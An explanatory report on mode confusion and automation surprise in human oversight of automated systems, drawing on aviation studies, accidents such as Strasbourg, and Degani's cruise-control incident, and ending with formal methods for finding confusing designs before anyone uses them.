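# Interfaces for non-experts who oversee automated systems, and the problem of mode confusion

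## What is a mode, and what does it mean to lose track of one?

A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input or situation can produce different results in different modes. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) illustrates the trouble that modes cause with a universal remote control, which operates a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder (VCR). A viewer presses "VCR" and then "play" to watch a film. When the telephone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" is a command for the television. To silence the film, the viewer has to press "TV" and then "mute".

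The remote does not show which mode is active. It has no display, and its buttons look the same whichever one the viewer pressed last. The viewer has to remember the mode, and a viewer who forgets cannot predict what "mute" will do, however well they understand the remote.

Modes exist because designers keep adding functions without adding controls. A digital watch has a few buttons for the time, the alarm, the timer and the stopwatch, and a fax machine also copies and prints. Andre and Degani expect more mode errors as more functions share the same controls. Modes can still be worth having, because a remote without them would need a separate button for every command of every device and would be very large. With a smaller remote, the user has to keep track of which mode it is in.

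### The basic terms

Pressing "mute" in VCR mode is a *mode error*: an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in another mode.

The error comes from *mode confusion*, which means being wrong about which mode is active or how that mode behaves. The viewer may think the remote is in TV mode when it is in VCR mode, or may know it is in VCR mode but think "mute" still silences the television. The difference matters for design because a small lamp beside the "VCR" button would correct the first mistake but not the second.

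*Automation surprise* is the moment when a system does something its overseer did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. An overseer is the person who monitors an automated system and is expected to step in. Andre and Degani call the phrase "ill-defined yet commonly used", so it helps to use it only for that moment. The same kind of event occurs when a remote control doesn't do what its user expected and the film plays on at full volume, though a remote control is hardly automation.

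The viewer lacked *mode awareness*, which means knowing the active mode, what the system will do in it, and what it leaves to the person. In this case, the viewer needed to know that the remote was in VCR mode, that "mute" would have no effect, and that they had to press "TV" first. Andre and Degani's own definition covers the system's future behaviour as well as its present state, so a person who can name the mode but cannot predict what the system will do in it has only part of what they need.

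Mode confusion doesn't always lead to an error or a surprise. If the telephone never rings, the viewer can be confused about the mode for the whole film without making an error or noticing anything odd. Surprises can also have other causes, such as a flat battery, even when the viewer knows the mode. Counting only errors or surprises will therefore miss some of the confusion and include some events unrelated to modes.

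### From text editors to systems that change mode by themselves

The term "mode error" comes from early computer text editors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 reports of slips, or unintended actions. Many early editors had a text mode, in which typed letters went into the document, and a command mode, in which the same letters were instructions. People lost track of the mode and typed text in command mode. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage.

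Norman classed mode errors as failures in forming an intention. The person misreads the situation, then correctly carries out a plan that suits the situation they think they are in. Acting carefully therefore does not help much. Someone who types "edit" slowly and accurately in command mode still loses the manuscript. Norman's category also covered errors that did not involve a machine with modes, such as a man who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in", although Norman allowed that force of habit could also explain that case. Most of his examples came from computers, but he pointed out that autopilots and digital watches have displays whose meaning depends on the mode, so a person can misread the display as well as press the wrong button.

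The early remedies followed from this diagnosis. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), Norman turned his classification of slips into advice for designers. For mode errors, he recommended better feedback. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a collection of published guidelines, summarizes this as making the state of the system clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form. Andrew Monk tested one version of this in 1986 by adding a sound to each keystroke that differed with the mode. Mode errors fell by a third, a useful reduction for a simple change, but most of the errors remained.

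The interface designer Jef Raskin later made the user's attention part of the definition. In his book *The Humane Interface*, an interface is modal for a given gesture when its response depends on its current state and the user's attention is not on that state. The Shift key is harmless by this definition because the user has to hold it down and so can hardly forget it, while Caps Lock causes trouble as soon as the user thinks about something else. This report defines a mode as a property of the machine, whether or not anyone is attending to it. Raskin's definition is still a good warning about automation, because people automate a task largely so that they can attend to something else, which is the condition he thought dangerous.

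A text editor waits for the user to type, and nothing goes wrong however long they take. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the classic idea of mode error had become too narrow for systems that can act without waiting for input. Their main case is the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff through landing. It changes mode when a pilot gives it a command, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to prevent the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A mode change that the overseer did not directly command is an *indirect mode change*. Even a deliberate button press can have an unexpected result, since the same button may activate different modes depending on the state of the system.

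With the ordinary remote control, viewers can keep track of the mode by remembering which buttons they pressed. If the remote went back to TV mode by itself after ten idle minutes, a viewer who relied on that memory would be wrong about the mode. When a device can change mode by itself, people also have to watch it or know its rules well enough to predict when it will change.

This means that the overseer of an automated system can err by doing nothing, whereas the user of a text editor errs by doing something, which psychologists call an error of commission. The automation has stopped doing a job, or never started, and the overseer does not step in because they believe it is being done. Sarter and Woods call these errors of omission, and they note that a wrong setting may have no visible consequence for a long time. Norman had already remarked that failures to act are harder to detect than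 wrong actions. In his account, to catch a slip, a person must be able to compare what they expected with what happened, and the two must differ. The viewer with the remote notices a difference within a second, because the sound carries on, but an overseer who wrongly does nothing may notice nothing wrong until the consequences appear.

Sarter and Woods therefore shifted the emphasis from mode error to mode awareness, which they describe as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Their evidence came from professional users, mostly airline pilots. They traced the difficulties to faulty ideas about how the automation works and to displays that make its behaviour hard to see.

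### Mental models and the questions people ask

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. The viewer's model of the remote control may simply be "the buttons control whatever I am watching". This model usually works, but it fails when the viewer presses "mute". The viewer then has little indication of which part of the model is wrong, and may just as easily conclude that the battery is dying.

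*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, traces the gap between a user's model and the machine through a chain of models. Designers begin with a conceptual model, an idea of the system that may be incomplete or inaccurate. The design team turns this into a concrete machine model, and then into an account of how the system works in its operating environment. The next step is the interface model, which contains the information that the designers expect the user to need. It necessarily leaves out much of the detailed behaviour behind each indication on the display, and manuals and training fill in some of what is missing. The user's own model is a simplified version of the interface model, and it depends on what the person has been able to learn and how they understood it.

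So the user works from a simplification of a simplification. This is unavoidable and usually harmless. For example, a person can use a remote without knowing its infrared codes. But a simplification causes harm when it leaves out a distinction that changes what the person should do. Barshi and colleagues add that the user's model decays with time and without recurrent experience, and that fatigue and stress degrade it further. Someone who understood a system when they bought it may not understand it a year later, when a rarely used mode first comes up.

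A user with a good mental model still needs to know which mode is active. A viewer who fully understands the remote but has forgotten the last button press can't tell which mode it is in, because the remote doesn't show it. The part of an interface that shows the active mode is the *mode display* (in cockpits, the flight mode annunciator). It is useful only to the extent that the user understands what the displayed mode means.

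People who lose track of a mode tend to ask the same questions. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied the arrival of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens and automation replaced many of the dials and much of the manual flying. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he followed Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Sarter and Woods credit Wiener with the three questions most often asked on an automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth question, which is how in the world the crew got into that mode. Barshi and colleagues credit Wiener with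 all four, and report that pilots still ask questions like these.

These questions are useful for testing an interface because each requires different information. To answer "What is it doing?", the interface must display the active mode. Answering "Why?" requires the condition or command that brought the mode about, and answering "What will it do next?" requires the conditions under which the mode will change. Explaining how the crew got there requires a record of earlier changes. The universal remote provides none of the information needed to answer these questions.

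All four questions are about the machine rather than what the person should be doing meanwhile, perhaps because airline pilots have procedures that cover that. People without training have no such procedures to rely on, so "what does it leave to me?" may be their most pressing question.

### Overseers without training

A *non-expert* overseer is one without formal training on the system in question, so an airline captain is a non-expert in a rented car with unfamiliar driver assistance. General knowledge about modes is not much protection either. Degani had that knowledge, but a cruise control he had forgotten about still jolted his own car forward on an exit ramp.

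Drivers are the largest group of non-experts who oversee automated systems. At Level 2 of the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE International, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. A driver who looks away from the road at Level 2 is therefore making a mode error, even if nothing goes wrong. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a *take-over request*, a signal to resume control.

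Overseers also include patients who depend on a medical device at home and, more recently, users of AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or filling in forms on websites. Its *permission mode* determines which of these actions it may take without asking. Its *trace*, the record of its steps shown to the user, is often the user's main way to judge what it did.

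Pilots who move to a new type of airliner get more training than these people do. They take a course and keep learning well after it ends. In *Transition to Glass*, Wiener (1999) surveyed pilots on the first day of training, again three to four months after it, and once more when they had flown the aircraft for about a year. Airlines also send pilots back to the simulator for regular checks, where they can correct a mental model that has decayed. A car buyer gets a manual and perhaps a few minutes with the salesperson, and nobody checks a year later what the buyer believes about the car.

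An airliner also has a second pilot who can notice what the first one missed. Most drivers, patients and users of AI agents have no colleague whose job is to cross-check them. But a second person doesn't always help. Sarter and Woods point out that a system becomes harder to track when other people can give it commands without everyone's consent. Households where several viewers share one remote control have the same problem.

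The public also varies more in ability than airline pilots, who have passed medical examinations and a long selection process. A device on general sale has to work for people who are tired or who have poor eyesight or hearing, slow reactions, failing memory or little command of the language on the screen. A mode display that a pilot reads at a glance may be useless to much of the public.

The founding research deliberately gave little attention to such users. In the opening paper of the same NASA report, Woods explains that cognitive systems engineering, the field in which he and Sarter worked, should study experienced practitioners, or people much like them with extensive practice, because simple laboratory tasks can miss what matters in real work. That choice was sound for cockpits, but it means that applying the results to untrained people is an inference. It seems fairly safe to infer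 that untrained people also lose track of modes, since it would be strange if training made people worse at tracking them. The inference is much weaker for how often this happens, because a car has fewer modes than an airliner and its driver can see the road. It is weakest for remedies. Sarter and Woods recommend fewer and simpler modes, new kinds of training, and displays that show what the automation is doing and will do next. Most non-experts will never receive the training, so simpler modes and better displays have to make up for its absence.

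## Why does automation surprise even trained pilots?

Airline pilots receive the training that most overseers lack, and automation still surprises them. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that the risk of surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

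A crash at Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods analysed, seems to have involved all three. The pilot put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realizing it. In that mode the engines go to idle, the automation holds the selected speed by adjusting pitch, and any altitude limits programmed for the descent no longer apply. Pilots can enter open descent by pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, or by pulling the speed knob while in expedite mode. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one is enough to activate open descent. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close, expected no mode change, and so may not have been watching the mode display. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

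Weak feedback and a poor mental model also make each other worse. Pilots who see little of what the automation did cannot learn much from it, so their mistaken ideas persist despite experience. Because of those ideas, they do not know when to look at the mode display.

### A takeoff at 40 knots

Sarter and Woods looked for gaps in pilots' mental models by having 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience flying this aircraft for an airline. The other six were about to finish their transition training and had never worked in a glass cockpit, but they averaged more than 5,000 flight hours.

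The flight took about 60 minutes. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer sat behind them taking notes. Sarter and Woods knew from earlier surveys and training sessions where pilots tended to have trouble, and they built those situations into the flight. Some of the probes were events, such as a changed clearance or a lost radio signal. Others were questions, mostly asked in quiet moments while the simulator kept running, because the researchers wanted to know whether pilots could use their knowledge in flight and not just recite it.

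Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. But more than 14 showed gaps on seven other tasks, including aborting a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on.

The autothrottle controls engine power. At the start of the takeoff run, the pilot pushes the throttle levers forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle moves the levers to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. At 64 knots the mode changes to "throttle hold", and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. If the pilot aborts the takeoff at 70 knots, pulling the levers back is therefore enough to keep the power down. At 40 knots the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines will return to takeoff power while the pilot is trying to stop.

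Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles, using reverse thrust and braking manually, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realized what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Only four of the 20 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of those thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

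The pilots answered a question about the manoeuvre rather than flying it. Some argued afterwards that in a real abort, a pilot might feel the levers moving and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't know that the levers will move has no reason to guard against it. The three who remembered when prompted seem to have had a different problem, which Sarter and Woods call "inert knowledge". They knew how the autothrottle worked but did not apply that knowledge to the takeoff.

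The mode display shows both stages of the takeoff, but only five pilots expected to see both indications. Twelve named one of them, and three could not predict either. In another probe, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a change of heading and altitude. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work, a mistake that would delay a pilot trying to avoid a collision.

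### Pilots who did not know what they did not know

In the debriefing, some pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took this as a sign that pilots are overconfident about how well they understand the automation. They also compared the results with earlier surveys that had asked pilots whether they still did not understand some features of the flight management system. Pilots had more problems, and worse ones, in the simulator than the surveys had suggested, especially experienced pilots. The experiment itself did not measure confidence.

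That evidence is indirect. The flight included several rare and difficult situations within an hour, so it would have caused more trouble than ordinary flying even for pilots who judged their own knowledge correctly. But overconfidence is plausible because, as Sarter and Woods explain, pilots can stick to a few methods they know well, and the situations that would expose gaps in their knowledge seldom arise.

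A larger questionnaire study points the same way. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which automation that was working properly had done something unexpected. There were five events in all, and each pilot answered questions about three. Of the 178 pilots in the analysis, only eight said they knew little about aircraft automation. Their explanations were much less reassuring:

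| Event to explain | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the approach course after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn when told to just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

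The overshoot was easiest to explain because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty with a sharp turn. The last two events depend on stored data and calculations that the pilot cannot see. The low scores are a little less alarming because some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft a given pilot was flying. Still, neither experience with flying or automation nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who would do well.

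Experience did help in the 737 study, but mainly with things pilots do often. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would use it, so the aircraft did not respond. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. With experience, pilots seem to correct only the errors that everyday flying exposes.

### Looking at the mode display without noticing the mode

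Gaps in knowledge explain why pilots fail to predict a mode change, but a pilot could still read the new mode from the display. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover a mismatch from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from the display. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may not be enough time to recover.

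One reason is that an aircraft in the wrong mode can behave as expected for a long time. On a Boeing 747-400, entering a new cruising altitude can put the aircraft into a mode in which it will not start its descent unless the pilot takes a further step. Until the planned descent point, the aircraft flies level at the same altitude and speed as it would in the mode the crew expects, and only the mode display differs.

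The layout of the cockpit also draws pilots' eyes away from the mode indications. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) discusses a model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, which predicts where people look from how much an indication stands out, how often it changes, how easy it is to look at and how much it matters to the task. The basic flight instruments, such as those for speed and altitude, change most often and sit directly in front of each pilot, while few indications flash or change colour. What matters to the task depends on the pilot's understanding of the situation, and Mumaw and colleagues consider this understanding the most important influence on where pilots look. A pilot who doesn't expect a mode change therefore has little reason to look for one.

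*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which Wickens, Sarter and Mumaw tracked where pilots looked during a simulated flight. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. At three points, the experimenters made the mode display show a mode that did not belong in that part of the flight.

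*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) summarizes the results, which were published in 2007. Pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode display. Their glances at it averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other instruments on the same screen. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each of the three false modes, but in those 30 or more opportunities to notice that something was wrong, only one pilot did so, on one occasion.

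The test was harsh because the false modes changed only the display. A pilot who checked the speed and altitude would have found the aircraft flying as it should. The display did not alert the pilots, but eye tracking alone can't show whether they failed to read the mode or read it and saw nothing odd, because it records where people look, not what they take in.

Other experiments in Sarter's review suggest that pilots often do not look at mode changes at all. In one, pilots never looked at about 40% of 418 mode changes, and the rate did not differ significantly between changes caused by the pilot and those caused by the automation. In another, Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked them what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered the altitude and speed well, but they could say only whether some mode was engaged, not which one.

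A 2004 paper by Boeing researchers, quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), gives a similar estimate that trained pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box appears briefly around the new mode. Pilots may be even more likely to miss a change when the display signals it by removing an indication. In the 737 study, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indication vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that instrument.

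### The crash at Strasbourg

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed at Strasbourg after descending far too fast. The official report, as quoted by Rosenkrans, attributes the rate of descent to an unintentional command by the crew, who believed they had selected a different vertical mode on the autopilot. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes what is evidently the same accident, although it gives the year as 1991. In its account, the crew assumed the panel on which pilots set their targets was in flight path angle mode, but it was in vertical speed mode.

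Pilots can set a descent in feet per minute, using vertical speed mode, or as an angle in degrees, using flight path angle mode. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots entered both kinds of target in the same small window. A target of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, and the pilot had to check a separate indication to see which mode applied. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet per minute, so a descent of 2,500 feet per minute is almost four times as fast.

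At Strasbourg, the crew gave the automation a command in the wrong mode, as a user of an early text editor might have done. The automation had not changed mode unexpectedly. Weak feedback and a mistaken belief were enough to cause the error, so a fatal mode error does not require all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions.

Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, staged the same mismatch in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in flight path angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the aircraft to vertical speed mode, and it began to descend too fast. Unlike the false modes in the 747 experiment, this one changed how the aircraft flew, so the pilots could have caught it from the ordinary flight instruments, but ten of the 12 did not detect it until the aircraft was well off its intended path.

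### How often does this happen, and how much does it matter?

These studies concentrate on situations that researchers expected to cause trouble, and accidents are the cases that ended badly, so neither can show how often automation surprises pilots in ordinary flying. Woods and Sarter themselves offer some reassurance, reporting that breakdowns between crews and automation occur only occasionally in airline operations and that most have no significant consequences.

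Rosenkrans describes two milder cases that pilots reported to NASA in 2007. On a DC-9 at 34,000 feet, the first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb mode while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. An alert went off 250 feet higher, and he brought the aircraft back down. On a Boeing 737, the mode changed after the aircraft flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected their heading, when they were about 70 degrees off course. Neither crew caught the problem from the mode display.

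The DC-9 report also shows why it is hard to say how many surprises are due to mode confusion. The crew were briefly wrong about the active mode, but they understood altitude hold, and the cause was a careless hand movement. Mauro and colleagues list undetected sensor failures as another source of surprises, and a better mode display would do little to prevent those. Voluntary reports can't show what share of surprises comes from mode confusion, because pilots can't report confusion they never notice.

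Woods and Sarter see a surprise as a failure of coordination between the pilot and the automation, and they reject the choice between blaming one or the other. The designers they heard from often gave a simpler explanation, that the system had performed as designed and the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter's account seems right for the autothrottle, which did what its designers intended and which most of the 20 pilots would have mishandled.

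One explanation for why so few surprises end in accidents is that pilots and airlines have learned to work around the automation. They avoid features that have caused trouble, warn colleagues, and teach crews when to switch the automation off. If this is correct, much of the safety comes from the people rather than the design.

### What carries over to people without training

A driver or a patient has none of these workarounds on the first day with a new device, so the consequences may not be as mild as they are in airline flying. The three conditions can also arise outside flying, because any system can act without an immediate instruction, give weak feedback and have a user who only partly understands it.

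Non-experts probably also share pilots' preference for watching what the machine does rather than its mode display. This is a sensible habit for anyone concerned mainly with where the vehicle is going. If pilots who have learned what each mode means can look straight at an indicator showing the wrong mode without noticing, designers should not expect much from a small label on a dashboard.

The percentages do not apply directly to consumer devices, partly because many have far fewer than the 25 or so modes that the Boeing researchers counted on a typical airliner. A simpler device with a more prominent display might do much better than the 30–40% estimate, and a worse design might fall below it. Pilots also share the work of watching the display, while someone driving alone has to both drive and monitor. In one simulator experiment that Sarter reviews, the monitoring pilot looked at the mode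 display about every four seconds, more than twice as often as the pilot who was flying.

It is less clear whether untrained users are overconfident in the same way. Pilots have passed a course and flown for years without incident, both of which could make them overconfident. A new user has done neither and might be more cautious at first, or might assume that the device does what its name suggests. Researchers would have to test drivers and patients to find out.

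Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. Pilots with thousands of flight hours had not reliably worked these out for themselves, so untrained users can't count on learning them through practice.

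## Can a design be checked for mode confusion before anyone uses it?

Some causes of mode confusion can be found in a design before anyone uses it, because they depend only on what the machine does and what it shows. The cruise control that surprised Asaf Degani is an example.

Andre and Degani describe an incident in which Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. Bored and tired, he set the cruise control at that speed. When the rain stopped a few minutes later and the traffic sped up, he overrode the cruise control with the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and nothing in the car showed that it was. The exit ramp ran downhill and then uphill to a curve at a busy intersection. He took his foot off the accelerator to slow down, but just below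 40 mph the cruise control took over again. The jolt made him lose control as the car sped into the intersection, which luckily was empty.

### Two states that look the same

Andre and Degani place the car and driver at one of five levels, which have nothing to do with the SAE levels of driving automation. Short names make them easier to follow:

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | What changes the level |
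|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Off | Driver | Switching on leads to 2 |
| 2. Ready | On, no speed stored | Driver | Pressing "set speed" leads to 5 |
| 3. Paused | On, speed stored | Driver | Pressing "resume" leads to 5 |
| 4. Overridden | On, speed stored, engaged | Driver, with the accelerator | Slowing to the stored speed leads to 5; braking leads to 3 |
| 5. Active | On, speed stored, engaged, in control | Cruise control | Pressing the accelerator leads to 4; braking leads to 3 |

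Switching the cruise control off returns it to level 1 from any state. Only the change from overridden to active happens without a direct command, when the car slows to the stored speed. On the ramp, Degani lifted his foot from the accelerator but didn't tap the brake, which would have paused the cruise control.

To predict what a machine will do next, a person must have an accurate model of its states and transitions, notice the events that cause the transitions, and know the current state. Andre and Degani add the strict condition that the display alone should reveal the current state, so that nobody has to remember earlier steps.

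This gives a test that a designer can apply to a diagram. Let δ(s, e) be the state that follows when event e happens in state s, and let d(s) be what the user sees in state s. The design fails if it has two states s and t, and an event e, for which

d(s) = d(t), but δ(s, e) and δ(t, e) differ in a way that matters to the user.

In Degani's car, the controls look identical at level 2 (ready) and level 4 (overridden) because the switch is at "on" in both. Suppose the car slows to 40 mph with no foot on a pedal. If it is at level 2, it stays there and keeps slowing, but if it is at level 4, it moves to level 5 and holds its speed. A driver who understands cruise control perfectly but does not remember the last ten miles cannot tell which will happen. Andre and Degani call this combination of driver and car non-deterministic, although the cruise control follows its rules exactly.

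An "engaged" lamp that lights at levels 4 and 5 would separate the two cases, because it would be dark at level 2. Drivers can tell levels 4 and 5 apart by whether they are pressing the accelerator. But the lamp would not show the speed at which the cruise control will take over, and a driver who has forgotten setting it has probably forgotten the stored speed of 40 as well, so the car would have to display that speed too.

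### Running the user's model alongside the machine

Whether a display shows enough depends on what "matters to the user" means. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) define this in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* by requiring a formal statement of the user's task. In one of their examples, a machine always reaches the same final state but can get there by two routes. The display can leave out the route if the task is only to reach that state, but it has to show the condition that decides between the routes if the task is to follow a particular one.

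They also drop the assumption that the user's model is perfect. Their method runs a model of the machine alongside a separate model of what the user believes, which they draw from manuals and training. Each time an event changes the machine's state, the user's model follows its own rule for that event. The designer repeats this for every combination of states that the two models can reach.

Suppose a driver thinks that pressing the accelerator cancels cruise control, as braking does. The two models then separate within three steps:

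| Event | Machine | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "set speed" at 40 mph | Active | Cruise control holds the speed |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Overridden | Cruise control is cancelled |
| Driver lifts the foot and the car slows to 40 mph | Active | Cruise control is still cancelled |

Degani and colleagues look for two faults in the combined model. If the machine can make a move that has no counterpart in the user's model, the user's model is wrong. If what the user sees as one event can lead to different results that matter for the task, the user's model is too coarse, even if everything in it is true. A driver who thinks "sometimes the car takes over again when I slow down" has a model that is too coarse in this way.

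Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) report in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* that, in a later version of the method, Degani and Heymann search the combined model for three kinds of mismatch, named "error", "blocking" and "augmenting" states. The last row of the table is an error state, because the driver believes the car is in one mode when it is in another. The missing return to active is a blocking problem, because the car makes a change that is not in the driver's model. In an augmenting state, the driver expects a change that the car will not make, such as "resume" working before any speed is stored.

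Designers can use the same reasoning to find the simplest adequate display. They start with the coarsest grouping of states that the task allows, and split a group only where the same event would lead to different outcomes. For the cruise control, the coarsest grouping is "the driver controls the speed" (levels 1 to 4) and "the car controls the speed" (level 5). When the car slows to 40 mph, the driver stays in control at levels 1, 2 and 3 but not at level 4, so level 4 needs its own indication. If drivers only need to know what will happen after they lift a foot, the designer can stop there. If they must also be able to predict what the "resume" button will do, ready (level 2) and paused have to look different, because ready has no speed to resume. The simplest adequate display therefore depends on the task, and a designer who forgets part of the task will get a display that is too simple.

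### An autopilot and its missing altitude

Degani and colleagues applied the method to an airliner's autopilot. They built the machine model from extensive simulator flights and the user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The pilot selects a target altitude, and as the aircraft approaches it, the autopilot automatically enters a capture mode and levels off. The pilot's task was to know, at every moment, whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the selected altitude.

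The trouble arises when a pilot selects a new target during the capture. In a climb, the autopilot will still capture the new target if it is higher than the altitude at which the capture began. If the new target is lower, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit. Suppose the capture began at 26,000 feet and the aircraft has reached 26,500. A new target of 26,200 feet is safe, but 25,800 leads to an unlimited climb. No cockpit display shows the altitude at which the capture began, and the manuals gave a different rule, by which any target below the aircraft's current altitude cancels the capture. In the combined model, the event "pilot changes the target" therefore led from capture to two outcomes that the pilot could not tell apart.

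A pilot's report to NASA describes such a change going wrong. An aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, which cancelled the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

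The incident supports the analysis only in part. The target of 24,000 feet was far below the point where the capture began, so the manual's rule and the autopilot's real rule gave the same result, and the missing altitude made no difference. Another fault that Degani and colleagues identified fits the incident better. The mode display shows "vertical speed" both for a climb towards a target and for a climb without one, and the pilot can tell them apart only by comparing the selected altitude with the current one. The researchers report that many pilots do not know this.

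### A checklist and an exhaustive search

Building two complete models takes time, and a designer may want a quicker way to find suspicious features. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled a list of six with her colleagues. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, name them and apply the list to a flight management system. Most of the examples here come from other systems:

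| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | At Strasbourg, as Bredereke and Lankenau report, "3.3" meant 3,300 feet per minute to the autopilot and 3.3 degrees to the crew |
| Inconsistent behaviour | One speed warning requires the pilot to act, and its opposite does not |
| Indirect mode change | The cruise control takes over when the car slows to the stored speed |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | Nothing in Degani's car showed that the cruise control was engaged |
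| Limits on the operator's authority | An autopilot applies a protection that the pilot cannot override |
| Unintended side effect | Selecting a new altitude cancels the levelling-off |

Rodriguez and colleagues based their model on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner and invented much of what the guide left out. In their version, if the aircraft descends too fast, the automation switches to an overspeed mode by itself, levels the aircraft off, and resumes the descent when the speed has fallen three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears on another screen, but the mode display does not change. The model showed both an indirect mode change and a lack of feedback. They suggested announcing when the descent stops and restarts, which would make the indirect change easier to notice but would not remove it.

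The inconsistent speed warnings come from the same system. When the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, an "add drag" message appears and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. When the aircraft is too slow, a "reduce drag" message appears, but the pilot need not do anything, because the automation adds thrust if the speed falls ten knots below the target. This difference makes the diagram of the pilot's task asymmetric.

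A checklist of this kind finds features that may be dangerous. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human-factors experts to decide which ones actually are. This makes sense because many useful automated features change mode without a direct command, and a designer who removed them all would lose much of the automation.

Checking by hand also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A model checker is a program that searches every state a model can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated condition. The computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues used one called Murφ to analyze a well-known incident, which Bredereke and Lankenau recount. The captain of an MD-88 airliner had set the autopilot to capture 5,000 feet. An adjustment to the vertical speed then disarmed the capture without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past 5,000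 feet.

Rushby's group wrote the autopilot and the pilot's assumed mental model as a single set of rules. At each step, Murφ applies the rules whose conditions are true, then checks statements that should always hold. For the MD-88, one such statement might be that the capture is armed whenever the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. A sequence of events that violates this statement could surprise the pilot, and the designer can follow the sequence to see how the violation happened.

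The analyst could not compare the machine and the pilot directly because one set of rules described both, so agreement between the two models had to be expressed as separate conditions. Bettina Buth, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, modelled the MD-88 case again with a separate description of each, which a tool called FDR could compare directly. Rushby later accepted that this approach was better.

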